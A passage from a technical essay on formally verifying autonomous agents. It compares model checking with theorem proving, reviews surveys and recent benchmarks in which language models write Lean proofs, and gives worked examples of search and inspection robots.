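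The obvious fix is to take the range from the battery software and the distance from the map rather than from the model. The extra premise then concerns a sensor, which engineers know how to test. VeriGuard instead uses a language model to fill in the policy function's arguments, because an agent's data may be unstructured and fixed extraction code would be less flexible. This is reasonable for free text, but it adds an avoidable source of error when a number is available directly. Neither design helps with the case in the last row, since the gate has no information about which site the user meant.

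"The gate refuses any trip longer than the range it receives" would be an accurate description of this rover, while "the agent is formally verified" suggests a much broader guarantee.

### Symbolic decisions or proved limits

Agiollo and Omicini want to keep an explicit decision layer. They criticise the trend, which they call eliminativism, of dropping beliefs, goals and intentions because a learned model seems to manage without them. They would rather let the model propose intentions and plans and have symbolic code check them. Verification is a strong reason to keep the explicit layer. Fisher and colleagues require that an agent never intend what it believes will cause harm, and this requirement makes sense only if the agent has beliefs and intentions that someone can inspect. A gate like the rover's receives an action and its arguments, which may not reveal why the agent chose that action.

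Proved limits are useful because they leave the model free to handle requests that no programmer foresaw. Miculicich and colleagues do the slow verification before deployment, so each action needs only a quick check. Many requirements, especially those about data access, forbid individual actions, so a gate that checks each action can enforce them.

The second view is more convincing for an assistant that answers doctors' questions from hospital databases. Nobody could write a plan for every question, and it is more important to the hospital to guarantee that the assistant never reveals certain information than to prove that it always answers. The second view is less convincing for a search robot, because a gate can stop the robot from leaving too early but cannot make it search.

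The two approaches can also be combined. In one system from Agiollo and Omicini's review, a decision tree's recommendation enters the belief base of a Jason agent, and the agent decides whether to follow it or rely on what experts have encoded. A search robot could use a language model in the same way. The hand-written program keeps a list of unsearched rooms, and the model suggests which to search next. If the suggested room is on the list, the robot goes there. Otherwise, the program picks a room. If every search ends, the list gets one room shorter each time, so a robot with 20 rooms finishes after 20 searches however bad the suggestions are. The proof needs no assumptions about the language model, but the program must stop waiting if no suggestion arrives.

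## Why proof is rare at the decision layer, and when it is worth its cost

It took only a few lines to prove that a search robot finishes searching its rooms no matter how bad a language model's suggestions are. Yet researchers have rarely proved anything about an agent's decisions, and most who verify those decisions use a model checker.

### How rare it is

The 2019 survey by Luckcuck and colleagues covers 63 papers on autonomous robots, and only three of them use theorem proving. Two concern controllers, one for a ground robot and one for a surgical robot, and the third concerns the roles robots can play in a team. None proves anything about a BDI program that selects plans, whereas four papers in the survey check such programs with AJPF.

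These numbers are rough, because Luckcuck and colleagues looked at only the first five pages of Google Scholar results and did not count Alechina and colleagues' vacuum cleaner, which appeared in the same period. But the 2020 review by Calegari and colleagues of logic-based technologies for multi-agent systems shows a similar pattern. According to Jensen and colleagues, it discusses model checking at length but does not mention theorem proving. The review concentrates on tools that are available and still being developed, which may be why it omits the earlier work with PVS.

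A newer survey, *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025), shows how outdated the 2019 counts are. It started from 20,764 search results and kept 181 papers from 2007 to 2024.

| | 2019 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 63 | 181 |
| Model checking | 32 (51%) | 130 (72%) |
| Theorem proving | 3 (5%) | 18 (10%) |
| Runtime monitoring | 3 (5%) | 24 (13%) |

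(A paper can count under more than one method.)

The two surveys used different search and sorting methods, so their percentages are not strictly comparable, but Azaiez and colleagues also find that theorem proving has recently become more common within their own sample. There are now about seven papers on model checking for each one on proof, compared with about eleven in the older survey. Their totals do not separate agents from controllers, so the increase could come mostly from controllers. Only a handful of additions since 2019 are at the decision layer, including Jensen's GOAL framework, the SimpleBDI model and the rover in Event-B.

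Model checking is popular mainly among researchers. *Testing, Validation, and Verification of Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (2022), a systematic review, lists the model checkers PRISM and Uppaal among the most widely used tools but finds very limited evidence that the published methods work in industry.

### Why researchers choose model checking

Luckcuck and colleagues blame the difficulty of the tools: provers require specialist knowledge, while model checkers run automatically and are easy to explain as a kind of exhaustive testing. (Two of the survey's authors, Dennis and Fisher, helped to develop AJPF, so they know one side of this comparison better than the other.)

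There is good evidence that proofs take a lot of work. Mendez and Kampik (2025), in *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?*, model a marketplace where a trusted mediator transfers goods and money between agents. They write the model in Soda, a language that compiles to Scala to run the program and to the proof assistant Lean to prove properties of it. As a demonstration, they prove that changing an item in a list does not change the list's length, and they report that even this took some effort.

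Part of the work comes from having two definitions of length. One is convenient for proofs and the other runs faster. In simplified form, where $x :: t$ is a list with first item $x$ and remainder $t$, they are

$$\begin{aligned}
&\mathit{len}([\,]) = 0, && \mathit{len}(x :: t) = \mathit{len}(t) + 1\\
&\mathit{loop}([\,], n) = n, && \mathit{loop}(x :: t, n) = \mathit{loop}(t, n+1)
\end{aligned}$$

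Direct induction fails to prove that $\mathit{loop}(l, 0) = \mathit{len}(l)$, even though the equation seems obvious. For the list $x :: t$, the first step of the loop gives $\mathit{loop}(t, 1)$, but the induction hypothesis covers only $\mathit{loop}(t, 0)$. Induction works for the stronger claim that $\mathit{loop}(l, n) = n + \mathit{len}(l)$ for every $n$. Somebody has to think of that claim, as with the second clause in the toy search robot's invariant.

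Labour cannot fully explain why proof is rare. Mitsch and colleagues accepted a lot of manual work to prove that a ground robot avoids collisions, because no model checker can visit every real-valued speed and distance. Xu and colleagues, who built CAN-verify, say that complicated tools have limited the adoption of formal verification for agents in general, including model checking.

Weak automation was a serious obstacle when verifiers worked with the original BDI logics, but today it explains less of why proof is rare. Existing provers cope well with Alechina and colleagues' small agent and with the formulas that Z-Machines and Event-B produce. Most of the remaining difficulty is in finding the invariant.

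What about the lack of a counterexample when a proof fails? Jensen and colleagues point out that Isabelle searches for counterexamples automatically, so a failed attempt need not leave the verifier with nothing. However, its counterexamples are less informative than a model checker's. Suppose someone tries to prove the toy search robot's leaving requirement without the second clause of the invariant. Isabelle could return this state:

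- The robot believes none of `found`, `area_empty` and `can_leave`.
- The step "add `can_leave`" is waiting among its intentions.

The requirement holds in this state and fails after the next step. But if beliefs persist, the robot can never get into this state, so the program has no bug and the invariant is too weak. A model checker starts from the initial state and follows the program, so any violation it reports is reachable in the model. This difference probably discourages programmers from using proof, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

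Jensen and colleagues suggest that proof is rare at the decision layer because of an accident of timing. When multi-agent systems became fashionable, researchers had just shown that model checking could verify software, so it was the obvious method to adapt. This plausibly explains how the work began, but timing alone does not explain why proof remained rare for two decades, because theorem provers were available too. Shapiro and colleagues had applied one, PVS, to agents by 2002.

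The kind of input each tool accepts may explain more. AJPF runs the agent's program and CAN-verify translates it automatically, whereas Jensen had to turn GOAL code into Hoare triples by hand. Mendez and Kampik suggest that researchers have neglected proof assistants for agents because these tools do not apply directly to the languages engineers write decisions in. Soda is meant to close this gap, but some of it remains. Soda represents natural numbers as ordinary integers in Scala, where adding one to 2,147,483,647 gives a negative number, while in Lean adding one to a natural number always gives a larger one. This overflow is unlikely to matter for the length of a list, but a proof in Lean would not show it.

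The best-supported explanation for why proof is rare is that the agents people verify are small enough to model check. The vacuum cleaner has 64 combinations of beliefs and goals, Jensen's block-fetching agent passes through six situations, and the aircraft missions checked with bigraphs have fewer than 900 states. For any of these, a proof would add little to what a model checker can show with less work. Conversely, when a team could not model check its rover's planner on grids larger than four by four, it used Event-B for the general case. Azaiez and colleagues suggest that state explosion may explain the recent growth in theorem proving. This evidence is partly circular, because researchers choose small examples that their tools can handle.

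### The case for proof

Jensen and colleagues accept that proof assistants have mostly served specialists working on limited cases, because applying them to much larger programs takes too much effort. But they argue that there should be less to verify in agent programs, because a language with built-in beliefs and goals can express complicated decisions in a short program.

Their own paper contains the main objection: agents have so many possible paths that any proof attempt will explode in size. A short program can behave in very complicated ways, and a proof has to deal with that behaviour. Induction over plans avoids the explosion, but someone still has to find the lemmas.

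In 2021, the evidence that theorem proving was feasible for these agents was an early, partial formalisation of GOAL. It was about 400 lines long and loaded in under a second. It proved the rules for mental states sound but did not yet verify an agent. In a table comparing verification methods, Jensen and colleagues put a question mark for theorem proving beside all five features of agent systems, from knowledge representation to environments. Jensen later answered some of these questions with a framework, but its five-action example took 1,100 lines, which does not support the idea that a compact program has a compact proof.

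Unbounded data is a better reason to use proof, because a proof can treat the number of rooms in a building as a variable. Jensen and colleagues come close to this argument when they complain that most agent verification uses limited logical languages. Higher-order logic would allow such a proof. Their propositional GOAL framework does not yet use this advantage for an agent's beliefs, but it does for programs, since its soundness theorem covers infinitely many of them. So far, the case for proving theorems about agent languages is stronger than the case for proving them about single agents.

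### Language models that write proofs

The effort that proof requires is changing quickly. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, says that verified compilers, operating-system kernels and cryptographic code already exist, but each took so much expert effort that verified software remains rare in production. Yao measures how much of this work language models can do. The model gets a formal specification and writes code and a proof in Lean. It can search Lean's mathematical library and use Lean's feedback to try again. With up to 50 model calls per problem, GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of 423 problems.

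Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, found similar progress on CLEVER, a set of 161 programming problems in Lean. Each problem has an English description and a human-written formal reference specification. The model must write its own specification from the description, prove it equivalent to the reference, write the program and prove that it meets the reference. In the original evaluation, no system completed all four steps for more than one problem. Of three newer systems, built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, the best completed all four for 59 problems. Where the reference was sound, the three systems produced a program with a proof for 67.9% to 92.3% of the problems.

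Lean rejects invented proof steps, so they do no harm here. If these results carry over to agents, they would remove much of the labour that has made proof unattractive. Many of Jensen's 1,100 lines prove small facts, such as that an action does not change a belief, and a language model could plausibly write them. But the benchmarks contain ordinary programming problems, and CLEVER's are single functions. An agent's reasoning cycle runs indefinitely and receives new percepts between steps, so its invariants may be harder to find. Yao also concludes that the field needs harder benchmarks drawn from modern code.

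Automation does not settle whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Sosso and colleagues found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of CLEVER's 161 problems, even though people had written the specifications carefully and the functions were short. CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. In 13 more problems, the English description had a valid reading that differed from the reference.

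The same thing can easily happen with an agent. Suppose an inspection robot must not report that it has finished until it has inspected every room. A verifier might write

$$\Box\big(B\,\mathit{finished} \Rightarrow \forall r \in L.\ B\,\mathit{inspected}(r)\big)$$

where $L$ is the list of rooms in the robot's belief base. If the list is empty because a map failed to load, the robot can report success without leaving its dock, and the formula is still true. A language model could prove this property for the program, and the proof would be correct.

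One safeguard is to have someone else formalise the same English requirement and then prove the two versions equivalent. CLEVER works this way, and Sosso and colleagues show the limits of the method. On the 80 problems with sound references, two runs with Claude produced a specification that counted as valid for 77, but an equivalence proof for only 61. Equivalence can fail even when neither person has made a mistake, because two people can read an ambiguous sentence differently. A proof of equivalence is also no use if both specifications are impossible to satisfy.

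Language models can also help with the audit. The three systems found the faulty references, sometimes with counterexamples, whereas an earlier check with automatically generated tests had flagged only 18 problems. Another easy test is to write a program for a robot that behaves obviously wrongly, such as one that reports success from its dock with an empty list. If that robot satisfies the formula, the formula is too weak. But only someone who knows what the robot is for can decide which behaviour counts as wrong.

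### Deciding whether to prove

Model checking is a sensible default for a single agent. The following questions help to decide when proof is worth the extra work.

1. **Is the number of relevant states finite and manageable?** If so, use a model checker. If it is too large, first look for a simpler model that keeps everything the property depends on. If it has no limit, only a proof can cover every case.
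2. **Will the program stay the same for long?** A model checker can rerun after every change, but a proof may need repair. If the plans change often, it is better to prove facts that do not depend on them, such as an invariant that every action preserves.
3. **Does the property hold whatever the sensors report?** If it does, either method can establish it. If it needs an assumption about the environment, the theorem should state that assumption and a monitor should check it where possible. If nobody can state a credible assumption, simulation and field tests are a better use of the time.
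4. **How many agents will rely on the result?** The cost of a proof about a language or an interpreter is spread over every agent that uses it.
5. **What evidence will the regulator accept?** It is best to ask before starting.

Luckcuck and colleagues say that regulators care more about the evidence of safety than about the method that produced it. According to Azaiez and colleagues, some standards recommend or even require formal methods, but this need not mean proof. In work covered by the 2019 survey, researchers used AJPF to produce certification evidence that a pilotless aircraft follows the rules of the air. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* proposes translating the checked properties into natural language, so that people without a formal background can compare them with the requirements. A regulator will probably learn more from a clear list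 of checked properties and assumptions than from a long Isabelle proof.

### An inspection robot with four plans

Consider a robot that inspects six rooms and has these plans for its goal of completing the patrol:

| Plan | Condition on beliefs | Body |
|---|---|---|
| Recharge | power is low | go to the dock and charge; set the goal again |
| Inspect | power is not low, and the robot is in an uninspected room | inspect the room; set the goal again |
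| Move | power is not low, the robot is not in an uninspected room, and some room is uninspected | go to an uninspected room; set the goal again |
| Finish | power is not low, and every room is inspected | report `finished` |

The robot is in one of six rooms or at the dock, each room is inspected or not, and power is low or not. This gives $7 \times 2^6 \times 2 = 896$ combinations. If each counted as one state, AJPF would take about 2 to 15 minutes at the speed of the satellite checks. A full check would have more states because it also tracks the agent's intentions, but it should still be feasible.

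A checker would also help while the program is changing. Suppose the verifier adds the report that a door is blocked and asks whether the robot always finishes. The robot does not, because if one door stays shut, Move keeps failing and no other plan applies. The programmer adds a fifth plan that marks the room as inaccessible and reruns the check. With a proof, the same change would require revising the definition of "finished" and every lemma that uses it.

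With 20 rooms there are about 44 million combinations, which would take ten weeks to check at seven states a second. That still does not make a proof necessary. If the robot visits the rooms in a fixed order, the model only has to record how many rooms the robot has inspected, and the number of combinations falls to $21 \times 21 \times 2 = 882$.

Proof becomes attractive if a manufacturer sells the robot for buildings of any size and its plans no longer change much. The leaving condition is easy to prove for any number of rooms, because Finish is the only plan that reports `finished` and its condition requires every room to be inspected. This assumes that no percept can withdraw `inspected` between the check and the report. The manufacturer would also have to make sure that each robot's list of rooms matches its building.

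### A reusable agent interpreter

For an interpreter, most of the answers are different.

| Question | Inspection robot | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| States | finite | unlimited, since it must run any program |
| Changes | frequent during development | rare once the language is stable |
| Environment | a few known kinds of report | any report the language allows |
| Reuse | one design | every agent in the language |
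| Evidence | claims about this robot's decisions | support for claims about many agents |
| Method | model checking and monitors | proof, with tests of the compiled program |

Checking one agent tests only the parts of the interpreter that the agent uses. For example, the mistake in SimpleBDI's published selection function never affects an agent whose plans all have the same priority, but it would block a proof that covers every plan library.

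Verifying an interpreter is worth the effort only if people use it. Luckcuck and colleagues note that many robotic applications are written in general-purpose languages such as Python, Java and C++, and that the expected need to verify special-purpose interpreters has not arisen. For an agent language with a few dozen users, checking each important agent may well take less work than verifying the interpreter.

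Even an interpreter proved correct will execute a bad plan as written, so each agent needs its own verification. But the proof makes that verification more useful, because a safety property that CAN-verify establishes for an agent under the semantics of CAN would also hold when a proved CAN interpreter runs the agent.
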